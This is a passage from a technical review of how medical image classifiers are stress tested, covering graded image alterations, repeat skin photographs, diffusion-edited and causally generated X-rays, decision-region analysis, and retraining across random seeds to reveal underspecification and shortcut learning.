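Testing at one strength can miss the point at which a model starts to fail. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) therefore uses progressive stress tests, which apply the same alteration at increasing strengths. The tests change contrast, brightness, sharpness and gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens mid-tones) in both directions, and also blur the images. Each of the five alterations has six levels of severity, which makes 30 altered versions of the test set.

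The researchers trained four types of network on 76,205 X-rays from the CheXpert collection and tested them on 38,240 others and on images from an outside collection, MIMIC-CXR. Two of the networks were convolutional, which means they analyze an image by combining small local patterns. One of these, DenseNet-121, has the same design as CheXNet. The other two were transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches and computes how they relate to each other.

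On unaltered CheXpert images, DenseNet and the basic vision transformer (ViT) performed almost equally well. Their AUCs for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and for "no finding" were all between 0.86 and 0.89 across groups of patients defined by race and sex. The AUC also stayed high under most alterations. But with the operating threshold fixed, the sensitivity and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients flagged) changed, much more for the convolutional networks than for the transformers. The two rates often rose or fell together, as they would if the alteration had shifted the scores of sick and healthy patients in the same direction. A hospital could correct this with a new threshold, but only if somebody noticed that the images had changed.

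The transformers' advantage may come more from their starting weights than from their design. When Islam and colleagues trained ViT without first pretraining it on everyday photographs, it became much less robust to the alterations, although its AUCs on unaltered CheXpert images were still between 0.86 and 0.88. The two versions would have looked interchangeable on an internal test. However, the main results don't report variation between random seeds, so chance may account for some of the differences between networks.

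Testing on external images revealed little more, since the alterations had similar effects on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. This differs from the bone-age result, where three alterations hurt performance only on external images, so developers can't assume either pattern.

Islam and colleagues also combined the alterations with a stratified test, because earlier stress tests had mostly reported averages over all patients. They found disparities for under-represented groups such as Black patients, who made up 7% of the CheXpert data. Training on images with varied gamma, contrast and brightness made the networks more stable, DenseNet in particular, but for some designs it worsened results for women even though the average improved.

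### Skin lesions photographed twice

Software alterations are a substitute for the variation that occurs in clinics. For skin lesions, researchers can compare the two directly, because clinics often photograph a lesion several times in one visit. Young, Fernandez and colleagues made this comparison in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), using networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles about as accurately as dermatologists do.

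The researchers set the threshold at a melanoma risk of 20.9%, where the model's sensitivity matched the dermatologists' on images from a veterans' teledermatology service. Of the 79 lesions with more than one photograph, 24 (30%) fell above the threshold in one picture and below it in another. When the researchers rotated or flipped single photographs or changed their brightness and contrast, the decision changed for 16 of 101 lesions (16%). The 95% intervals (about 21% to 41% and 10% to 24%) overlap slightly, but the comparison suggests that tests using simple alterations underestimate how much a model's answers vary in practice, perhaps because a second photograph differs in angle, magnification and lighting at once.

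Most alterations changed the predicted risk only slightly. The median change across three test sets was 1.4 percentage points, which matters only for lesions near the threshold. The 16% counts every lesion whose decision changed under at least one alteration, so trying more alterations can only raise it. The researchers had used the same kinds of alteration in training and were surprised that the networks remained sensitive to them. They suggest this is because training covers only some of the infinitely many angles by which an image can be rotated.

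Young and colleagues also tested their model's confidence. A model should be less confident about a disease it has never seen, but theirs was about as confident when it labelled two unfamiliar skin conditions melanoma as it was for real melanomas. It was also poorly calibrated on the teledermatology images, where it was right 77% of the time although its confidence implied 91% accuracy.

### Unrealistic alterations

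After the bone-age talk, a representative of 16Bit asked how often such alterations occur in clinical practice. Santomartino conceded that some were extreme, but said that rotated or badly exposed images were not unusual and that milder alterations had also increased errors. Testers could settle this dispute more easily if they first measured how much brightness, contrast and rotation vary in a hospital's own archive. Failures within that range predict errors in use at that hospital, while failures far outside it only indicate how much extra variation the model can tolerate.

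An alteration can also change the correct answer. Heavy blurring may erase a small lesion, and it is then reasonable for the model to stop flagging the patient. Flipping a chest X-ray left to right makes the heart appear on the wrong side, as it does in a rare but real condition. Before counting a changed output as an error, the tester needs a radiologist to confirm that the altered image still supports the original diagnosis.

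### Small groups and tests chosen afterwards

Stratified tests often leave few patients in each group. If a group contains 20 diseased patients and the model catches 16, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 92%. Even the large CheXpert test set contains only about 2,700 images of Black patients, so a finding present in 1% of them gives about 27 positive cases. Young and colleagues had too few patients with dark skin to test their models on that group. Finding "no significant difference" between groups of this size is weak evidence that the model performs equally well on them.

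Searching many groups until one looks bad can produce a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer can also run many tests and publish only those the model passed. Testers can reduce both problems by writing down the requirement, the groups, the alterations and the largest acceptable change before they see any results. Unexpected findings are still worth following up, but on new cases.

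### No agreed pass mark

Pacholec and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what stress testing includes or what counts as passing. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, compares two studies of disease detection from images. One study tested robustness with adversarial attacks, small changes designed to fool the model. The other trained a tuberculosis model on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones. A model that passed either test could be called "robust", but a hospital could not infer from that result how the model would do on the other test.

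Robustness can be defined in more than one way. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines it as the ability to maintain accurate predictions when images are perturbed. By that definition, a model that misses the same melanoma in every version of a photograph is not robust on that case. The model would still pass a contrastive test that counts only changed decisions, so testers need to report accuracy as well.

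Statistical significance is a poor pass mark, because even a trivial change becomes significant in a large enough test. A limit based on the clinical decision is better. Santomartino and colleagues came close to one by counting errors that change the diagnosis, but they had no agreed limit on how many were acceptable. *Comparative Analysis of Bone Age Estimation* also finds no universally accepted threshold for error in automated bone-age readings. One option is to compare the change an alteration causes in the model's reading with how much radiologists differ when reading the same X-ray.

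### What a pass leaves open

The number of cases also limits what a pass can show. If none of the 200 decisions in the worked example had changed, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 a year at a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays annually.

Developers can also train a model on the alterations used to test it. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a newer bone-age model with an average error of 5.6 months on altered images, compared with 6.8 months published for the 2017 winner. The newer model's developers had trained it on the same set of alterations, so the result shows that the training worked for those alterations but not how the model would perform on others. Islam and colleagues found that such training helped mainly against the alterations it included. To learn how a model performs on unfamiliar alterations, testers should keep some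 out of training, just as developers keep some patients out.

Simple alterations also cover only part of what differs between hospitals. Changes in brightness or sharpness imitate differences in scanners and image processing. Splitting the test set reveals problems with patient groups already in it, and resampling the cases can imitate a different disease prevalence. None of these methods can add patients the original hospital never saw or disease stages it rarely treats. For example, rotating or brightening an X-ray does not remove a chest tube, so testing a pneumothorax model on untreated patients requires new cases or generated images.

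## Stress tests that use generated images

Generative models are networks that learn from a collection of images to produce similar ones. A tester can use one to create images that the archive lacks, such as one of a patient with a chest tube but no pneumothorax, or one of a chest as it would look on another scanner.

Changing an image's brightness alters every pixel by the same rule, whereas another scanner's software may sharpen some structures more than others. Changing the brightness leaves the patient's anatomy the same. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* that simple alterations can also make models look more robust than they are, because developers often use the same kinds of alteration in training.

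### How RadEdit edits an X-ray

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, edit real X-rays with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, the researchers mixed each X-ray x with random noise,

noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a ranges from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost only noise), and the network learned to predict the noise. It also received a text, either the radiologist's summary or a list of findings, so it learned how the images differ when the descriptions differ. The training set held 487,680 chest X-rays from three American collections.

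To edit an X-ray, the tester writes a prompt and supplies two masks. The edit mask marks the area to change, and the keep mask marks the area that must stay the same.

1. The software adds noise to the X-ray in steps and stores every noisy version.
2. Working back from the noisiest version, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt (n₁) and once without it (n₀).
3. Inside the edit mask, the software uses n₀ + 15 × (n₁ − n₀) as the noise to remove, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt fifteenfold. Elsewhere it uses n₀, so the surroundings can adapt to the edit without following the prompt.
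4. Inside the keep mask, it puts back the stored version of the original, which undoes any change there.
5. After the last step, a separate image-text model compares the change in the picture with the change in its description. The researchers discarded edits that scored below 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

To remove a pneumothorax, for example, they put the edit mask over it and the keep mask over the chest tube. The prompt was "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common phrase in reports on normal X-rays.

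### RadEdit's results for classifiers

In CANDID-PTX, the collection used for the pneumothorax test, only 1% of the images show a tube without a pneumothorax. The test set had 16 such images, and editing produced 628 more.

For COVID-19, the researchers repeated the set-up that DeGrave and colleagues had criticised, with positive images from Valencia and negative ones from Boston. They then made 2,774 edited images by removing the signs of disease from Valencia images but keeping the markers and framing. In both tests, they also ran a comparison model whose training made the shortcut less useful.

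| Disease removed | Training of the model | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from different places | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Both from Valencia | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | CANDID-PTX labels only | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Another collection, with outlines of pneumothoraces and tubes | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The edited sets contain only negative images, so the last column shows specificity. A model that called every patient healthy would score 100%. The low scores therefore show that two models relied on shortcuts, but the high scores don't prove that the comparison models can detect disease.

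The comparison models help check whether flawed edits caused the errors. If the edits had left traces of disease, or added marks that look like it, the comparison models should also have produced many false positives. They classified about four in five of the same images as negative, so flawed edits probably don't explain most of the errors. The check is incomplete because an artefact can cause errors in one network but not another, and the two pneumothorax models differed in design as well as training. However, the pneumothorax test follows an experiment by Rueckel and colleagues, who had already found the same weakness using real X-rays that showed a tube but no pneumothorax.

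A direct check would be to compare the model's specificity on the edited images with its specificity on the 16 real ones. The comparison would be rough, because a model that got 3 of the 16 right would have a 95% interval of about 7% to 43%. Still, a specificity of 80% on the real images would have cast doubt on the edited ones.

### RadEdit's results for lung outlines

Pérez-García and colleagues also tested segmentation models, which outline the lungs. They added disease or a pacemaker to healthy X-rays but kept the lung borders in place, so the original outlines were still correct and could be reused. The table gives the Dice score, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the correct one, with 100 being a perfect match.

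| Test images | Trained mostly on healthy patients | Trained on varied patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) added | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation (a patch of filled lung) added | 85.9 | 88.1 |

This result is less clear than the ones for classifiers. On images edited to show a pacemaker or consolidation, the score of the model trained on varied patients fell about two-thirds as much as the other model's. The lungs may be harder to outline in these images, or the edits may have moved the lung borders slightly, and these explanations cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

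The method also has limits that better software would not remove. The tester has to suspect a shortcut before editing images to test for it, and someone has to draw the masks. RadEdit can't test a lung-outlining model on enlarged hearts, because a larger heart would change the correct outline of the lungs. In the 2024 conference version, Pérez-García and colleagues note that structures overlap in an X-ray, so it may be impossible to edit one without changing another.

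### Changing the scanner with a causal model

Stammel and colleagues change a property of the whole image, so they need no masks. They treat an image as the result of known causes and everything else:

x = g(s, u),

where s is the scanner, u is everything else that determines the image, and g is a network trained on real images. For a given X-ray, the software infers u, switches s to another scanner, and computes the image again with the same u. The anatomy should then stay the same while the scanner's effects change. The researchers call the result a counterfactual, an image of what the same patient would have looked like under the other condition. For chest X-rays they could also switch the patient's recorded sex. They assumed that scanner and sex affect the image but not each other.

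They tested pneumonia classifiers on PadChest, a collection of over 160,000 chest X-rays, and models that grade breast density on EMBED, a mammography collection. They trained three network designs, with three random seeds each, on one group of images, such as those from Philips scanners. They then measured how performance changed on generated and real images of the other group. The real chest X-rays matched the original test set in patient age and pneumonia rate, so a difference in prevalence could not explain the change.

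For comparison, they blurred the original images or altered their gamma, contrast, brightness or sharpness. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual change in performance, in hundredths. Performance is AUC for mammograms and average precision for chest X-rays. Average precision summarises positive predictive value across thresholds.

| Group the model had not seen | Generated images | Range for the five simple alterations |
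|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.3 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Women | 1.1 | 1.7 to 3.7 |
| Philips scanner | 1.7 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| IDC scanner | 3.2 | 3.1 to 8.6 |
| Other sex and other scanner (four combinations) | 0.3 to 3.2 | 1.1 to 12.2 |
| Mammography: Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Mammography: Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Mammography: Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The generated images predicted the loss most accurately in nine of the eleven comparisons. They were the worst predictor for the Lorad machine, where all the errors were small, and they clearly underestimated the loss on the Senograph 2000D. The researchers applied each simple alteration at a single strength and acknowledge that the right strength is hard to choose, so the simple alterations might have done better at other strengths.

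Across the chest scanner tests, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration. But the 0.93 figure pools Philips images, on which average precision fell, with IDC images, on which it rose. A test that predicts only this difference will show a high correlation.

Kendall's τ, which Stammel and colleagues also report, helps to separate the two. It is the share of pairs of results that the test orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, and it was 0.49. Nine models per scanner give 18 results and therefore 153 pairs, of which 81 compare a Philips result with an IDC result. If the test ordered all 81 correctly and the other 72 at random, τ would be about 81/153, or 0.53. The generated images therefore predicted which scanner would cause a loss, but there is little sign that they predicted which model would handle that scanner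 best. A developer choosing between equally accurate models needs the second prediction. The evidence is stronger for the tests that switched the patient's sex, where τ was 0.70, too high to come only from the difference between the two groups.

### Generators that learn the same shortcut

A generator learns from the same kind of hospital data as a classifier, so it can learn the same false associations. When Pérez-García and colleagues removed a pneumothorax using the method from *LANCE* (2023), an earlier stress test that edits images by text alone, the chest tube disappeared too. A classifier that detects only tubes would pass a test on such images. Using software to choose the area to edit did not solve the problem, because that area often included the tube.

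The causal model could have a similar fault. Cohen, Luck and Honari warned in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) that a network trained to make images resemble those of another group may add or remove signs of disease if that group is sicker or healthier. About 6% of the PadChest test images from one scanner showed pneumonia, compared with 2% from the other. Stammel and colleagues did not give their generator disease labels, so it could have learned cloudier lungs as part of one scanner's style. The close match with real results for most groups makes a large effect of this kind unlikely, but no radiologist checked the images, and the researchers leave that to future work.

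*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that exaggerating a prompt's effect on an image can also strengthen attributes that should stay fixed, and proposes setting the strength separately for each group of attributes. RadEdit limits this problem by exaggerating the prompt's effect only inside the edit mask, but this depends on a good mask.

*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) tested RadEdit with one generic mask per disease instead of an outline for each patient. Other networks then estimated the patients' race and age from the edited X-rays. The AUC for race was 0.80, compared with nearly 1.00 on real images, and the correlation between estimated and true age fell from 0.89 to 0.48. Min and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and RadEdit would probably do better with precise masks, but a hospital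 without hand-drawn outlines would have to use something like the generic ones.

### Artefacts and unrequested disease

Realistic images can also mislead a test. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used text prompts to add diseases to normal X-rays. A radiologist and a radiology resident each reviewed 400 edited images and together judged 745 of the 800 realistic, although they saw no real images for comparison. But the editor often enlarged the heart when the prompt did not call for it. This happened in 92% of the images meant to show oedema, which often accompanies heart disease, and in 35 to 50% of those for each of the other findings.

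Cooke and colleagues then tested four existing X-ray models. Adding one disease to an image raised the models' scores for others, which the researchers took as evidence of shortcuts. Some of those higher scores may have been correct, because the edit sometimes also added the second disease. Two of the models also tended to report oedema whichever disease the researchers added. A shortcut could cause this, but so could a faint haze left by the image editing.

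People may not be able to see such traces. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that neural networks easily distinguish real photographs from generated ones, even when the generated ones look real to people. However, the photographs were not medical, and errors on generated images still broadly tracked errors on real ones.

A tester can check for artefacts by running the editor on the same X-ray with a prompt that asks for no change. If the classifier's score still moves, the editing process has caused at least part of the effect. The tester also needs to measure separately whether the requested change appeared and whether everything else stayed the same. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) points out that an editor can preserve the original perfectly by copying it, without making the requested change.

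### Decision-region analysis

Another approach gives up on realism. Burgon, Petrick and colleagues (2024), in *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, blend three real X-rays from patients of the same class and subgroup,

v = a × x₁ + b × x₂ + c × x₃, with a + b + c = 1,

and vary the weights to get many virtual images. No patient looks like these blends, but they show how the model responds to images near the real ones. If it gives most blends of negative cases the label "negative" but far fewer blends of positive cases the label "positive", then "negative" is its preferred class.

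The researchers trained models to recognise COVID-19 status, sex, race and age group from chest X-rays of Black and white patients in their 40s or 60s. Every model was biased towards one class, although the ordinary test had shown similar accuracy for both. On patients of other races or ages, the COVID-19 model had almost the same AUC but correctly classified 76% of negative patients and only 57% of positive ones, which is the kind of error the analysis had pointed to. The sex model was also biased towards one class on patients from groups it hadn't been trained on. The race and age models showed little or no such bias when the correct answer was a class they had been trained on.

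The method originated at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now offers it as software. According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the tool is meant to indicate whether false positives or false negatives are more likely in new groups. It doesn't predict how many errors a model will make, and Burgon and colleagues caution against using it to rank models. All the patients in their study came from one image repository, so the study did not test the method at a separate hospital.

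### Checking the predictions at new hospitals

Stammel and colleagues made the most direct comparison with real images, but those images came from the same collections as the training data. They had also trained their generator on images taken on the target scanners. This is a reasonable requirement, because a hospital could supply such images without disease labels. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the method works for a hospital with different patients and working practices.

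To test whether generated images can predict a model's loss at a new hospital, researchers could give the generator unlabelled images from a hospital not used to develop the models. They would record the predicted loss for each of several models before measuring the real loss on cases that the hospital's radiologists had labelled by the original rules. For comparison, they should also predict the same models' losses using simple alterations tuned to the brightness and contrast of the hospital's images. They would have to repeat this at many hospitals, because even a hundred models tested at one hospital would provide little evidence of how well the method predicts losses at another.

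Testers could check the scanner conversion more closely using patients who had X-rays on two different machines within a few days. They could convert the first X-ray to the second machine's style, then compare the classifier's score on the converted image with its score on the real second X-ray. Pairs taken on the same machine would show how much the score varies when the machine doesn't change.

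## Retraining a model several times to expose underspecification

If a bone-age model misreads an upside-down X-ray, a tester who has only that model can't tell whether another training run would have produced a better one. To find out, the developer has to retrain the model several times and run the same stress test on each resulting model.

### The retraining protocol

D'Amour and colleagues used the same procedure in every field they studied:

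1. Retrain the model several times on the same data, changing only a choice that should not matter, usually the random seed.
2. Confirm that the copies get nearly equal results on the internal test, so that a developer would have no reason to prefer one of them.
3. Run the same stress tests on every copy.
4. Judge whether the copies differ by more than chance would explain.

The last step is the hardest, because ten copies never score exactly alike. D'Amour and colleagues compare the spread in stress-test scores with the spread on the internal test, or with the gap between different network designs. They also check whether the stress-test scores correlate with the internal scores. If the copies that do best under stress were also slightly better internally, the copies were not equivalent, and a more precise internal test could have revealed which were better. Finally, they check whether the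 differences are systematic, meaning that the copies process certain kinds of case differently rather than just making scattered errors.

The average result matters too, because a structural failure lowers every copy's score. In an experiment on everyday photographs, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network, whose accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. All the copies shared most of that 56-point fall, so choosing a different seed would not have avoided it. The wider spread is the sign of underspecification, and the copies' results on ordinary photographs did not clearly indicate which would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

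A wide spread in results among retrained copies of a model is evidence of underspecification, but a narrow spread does not rule it out, because the random seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in a training pipeline.

### Retinal photographs from an unseen camera

D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on retinal images from the United States and India. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth.

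The copies' AUCs varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation is expected, because the fifth camera supplied only 287 images, while the standard set had 3,712. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of images, so they would be about 3.6 times as large in the smaller set. D'Amour and colleagues compared the standard deviations of the AUCs on the two sets, using the jackknife (which recalculates a result with parts of the data left out) to estimate the uncertainty of each. The difference was 2.47 standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

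That p-value may overstate the evidence. As described, the comparison accounts for the uncertainty in each standard deviation but does not subtract the extra spread that a small test set creates. A fairer test would be to draw many random sets of 287 images from the standard test set and count how often the copies differ as much as they did on the fifth camera.

The calibration results also support the finding. Two of the ten copies had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with that camera could get different risk estimates for its patients depending on which copy it received. The researchers show this comparison for only these two copies, so it is hard to say how typical the difference is.

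### Skin conditions and skin type

The second imaging model identifies skin conditions from photographs. D'Amour and colleagues again fine-tuned ten copies of the model, each from different starting weights, and measured accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

For skin type, the researchers did check how much the copies' accuracies would vary by chance in such small groups. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the images, which kept each group's size but removed its connection with skin type. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the accuracies varied at least as much as in the real group.

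| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and in four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time (1 − 0.97⁴). D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, which seems right. With 109 images of type V, the test could detect only a very large difference between copies.

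### Kidney injury and the timing of blood tests

The third medical case uses patient records instead of images. Every six hours, the model predicts whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Most patients have it measured in a routine early-morning round, while staff order extra measurements at other times for patients who worry them. The overall rate of kidney injury barely changes over the day, but among patients with a creatinine measurement, the rate was 6.2% between midnight and 6 am and 9.2% between 6 pm and midnight. A model can therefore use the time of a test as a clue, but another hospital may schedule its tests differently.

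D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three network types (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM), all of which process a record as a sequence. For the stress test, they shifted the times in each patient's record by a fixed amount. In a harsher version, they also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. They scored the models on a measure that summarises positive predictive value across thresholds and adjusts for how common the condition is.

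Across all 15 models, the gap between the best and worst model in each part of the day grew from 1.1–1.2 points on the original records to 1.6–2.0 points after both changes. These gaps reflect both the seed and the network type. The table separates the two effects, using scores from the paper's appendix averaged over the four parts of the day.

| Network type | Original records: mean score | Original records: gap between seeds | Both changes: mean score | Both changes: gap between seeds |
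|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRU | 35.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 0.5 |
| UGRNN | 35.6 | 0.4 | 34.3 | 0.7 |
| LSTM | 36.4 | 0.3 | 35.0 | 0.4 |

The gap between seeds grew for every network type, but it stayed smaller than the loss of 1.2 to 1.9 points that all the seeds shared. Most of the decline therefore looks more like a structural failure than underspecification. Some of it may not be a failure, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests contained real information about the patients. The LSTM models scored highest on the original records and, apart from one near-tie, after the changes, so the internal test helped to choose between network types.

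Individual decisions provide stronger evidence of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues compared two LSTM models that differed only in their random seed. When they moved early-morning measurements to the evening and deleted the other blood tests, one model stopped flagging patients at 1,700 time points and the other at 1,663. Only 646 of these were the same for both models. The lost flags were a small share of the roughly 333,000 early-morning measurements, but the seed largely determined which patients lost them.

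### Recent evidence from radiology

A small number of copies gives only a rough estimate of the spread in their results. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation based on ten copies runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. With three copies it runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times, and with 50 from 0.8 to 1.2 times. Ten copies are also too few for a useful correlation with internal results, because a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant.

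Lockfisch and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of each pretrained network and found that results on the tuning set poorly predicted which copies would do well on the test set. The copy whose settings the researchers had optimised was no better than the rest. For one design on breast ultrasound, accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points between copies, but the dataset was so small that chance could explain even that gap. Of the 1,000 models in the main experiment, only two were significantly worse than the best copy of their kind. These results confirm that an internal test often can't identify a best copy, but they don't show how the copies would differ at another hospital.

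The spread also depends on the task. *GLINT* (2026) gives results from three random seeds for a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. On ten measures of how well the model classified, located and outlined findings, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.032. A developer who finds that the seed has little effect on one task therefore can't assume the same for another.

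Some experiments also understate the effect of chance because they repeat only the last stage of training. *Cracks in Embeddings* kept its chest X-ray encoders fixed and retrained only the small networks on top of them, so networks built on the same encoder shared whatever it had learned, including any sensitivity to a particular scanner. In a test on language models, D'Amour and colleagues varied the seed in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning, and both seeds affected the stress-test results.

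*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares network designs across several chest X-ray collections. The drop in performance depended more on the choice of training and test collections than on the design. The network that did best on the NIH data flagged almost nobody in another collection (sensitivity 0.1%). AUC fell much less than threshold-dependent measures, so the operating threshold was probably part of the problem. The comparison suggests that differences between hospitals usually matter more than differences between models, although it varied the models' design and not their random seed.

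### When internal accuracy predicts external accuracy

There is also strong evidence that models with better internal results usually have better external ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared internal and external accuracy across more than 3,000 models, most of them trained on photographs. The models lost accuracy on new data, but the losses followed a consistent pattern. For 219 models tested on a remade version of a standard photograph collection, internal accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in external accuracy, after rescaling to make the relationship linear.

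This result and that of D'Amour and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality. Suppose external accuracy rises point for point with internal accuracy, apart from random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Among models whose internal accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, internal accuracy explains 99.8% of the external variation (25 / 25.04). Among retrained copies whose internal accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it explains only 20% (0.01 / 0.05). An internal test can therefore be good for rejecting weak pipelines even if it is poor for choosing between retrained copies from a strong one.

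The regular pattern also broke down in Camelyon17, the only medical dataset that Miller and colleagues discuss as a main case. It contains small patches of microscope images from breast cancer patients, and models classify each patch by whether it contains tumour tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. The variation remained large after the researchers averaged ten training runs for each type of model, so random seeds were not the only cause. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

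Sometimes the relationship reverses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes models for the same tissue images that did better at the new hospital and worse on the internal test. A similar pattern appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. Many of the models came from a method designed to find unusual solutions, so ordinary training may rarely produce such models. Where the pattern occurs, a developer who keeps the model with the best internal score will tend to discard the ones that work best at new hospitals. This is closer to structural failure than to underspecification, because internal accuracy conflicts with the desired behaviour.

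### Seed variation and claims that one model is better

Variation between seeds also weakens claims that a new method beats an old one. The usual comparison divides the difference in performance by its standard error, which reflects the limited number of test cases. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation from training:

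corrected SE² = SE² + δ_A² + δ_B².

SE is the ordinary standard error of the difference, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations of each method's results across random seeds. The formula is for models that outline organs or tumours; for classifiers, the researchers make the equivalent change by simulation.

Suppose SE, δ_A and δ_B are all 0.01. The corrected standard error is √0.0003, or about 0.017. A gain of 0.025 is then 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.5, and the probability that the apparently better model is no better rises from about 0.6% to 7%.

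A larger test set reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited test cases, the corrected standard error in this example would be 0.014, and differences between seeds alone would produce a gain of at least 0.01 about 24% of the time. Training both methods five times and comparing their averages, however, divides each δ² by 5, so the same gain of 0.025 equals 2.1 standard errors.

The weak point is the value of δ, which Sanchez and colleagues set at 0.01 based on published studies in which the standard deviation ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. No test set in those studies had more than 188 cases. In a test set that small, some of the variation between seeds arises because the copies happen to get a few different cases wrong. The ordinary standard error already includes part of this variation, so the correction may count that part twice. The researchers acknowledge that they may overestimate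 the problem for large test sets, though they expect variation within subgroups of patients to remain.

### Averaging the copies

A developer who has trained ten copies could average their predictions instead of choosing one, which makes the result depend less on luck. In one study that Sanchez and colleagues cite, averaging reduced the standard deviation of the AUC for a lymph-node classifier from 0.024 to 0.005.

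A stable result can still be a bad one. In the earlier two-feature example, averaging the models with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) gives weights of (0.5, 0.5), so the score is 0 whenever the hospital marker contradicts the lesion sign. If most training runs favour the marker, the average will too, and the whole system can fail even when some copies are right. Averaging also cannot correct a failure that all the copies share.

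Averaging had the same limit in the photograph experiment. It improved accuracy on ordinary photographs and on most of the stress tests. But on pixelated images, where the copies varied widely, the average of all 50 never did as well as the best single copy.

Combining different network designs does not always help either. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) averaged the predictions of a network pretrained on chest X-rays with those of one pretrained on everyday photographs. This changed the AUC by at most 0.003, and adding five networks pretrained on photographs lowered it. All the images came from the NIH collection, so the experiment did not test averaging at a new hospital.

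Instead of averaging the copies' predictions, Lockfisch and colleagues suggest having the system answer only when enough copies agree and pass the remaining cases to a doctor. How much work this saves depends on the task. The 50 copies were not unanimous on 1.2% of the blood-cell images for one network design, but on half of the breast ultrasound images for another. Errors that every copy makes would still go undetected, and they may be common at a new hospital if the copies share a shortcut.

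### Choosing the copy that passes

If some copies pass a stress test and others fail, the developer can keep one that passes. D'Amour and colleagues favour this over averaging when the copies vary widely. Teney and colleagues point out that a developer can't make this choice from internal results without further assumptions, and so needs outside data or expert knowledge of which features should matter.

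The score of the copy that does best on the stress test will usually be too high, because it partly reflects luck. Suppose ten copies are equally good and each stress-test score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the ten will then look about 3 points better than it is. Testing all the copies on the same cases reduces this bias, because the copies then share some of the error, but does not remove it. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen copy again on fresh cases, just as a model needs a test set separate from the tuning set.

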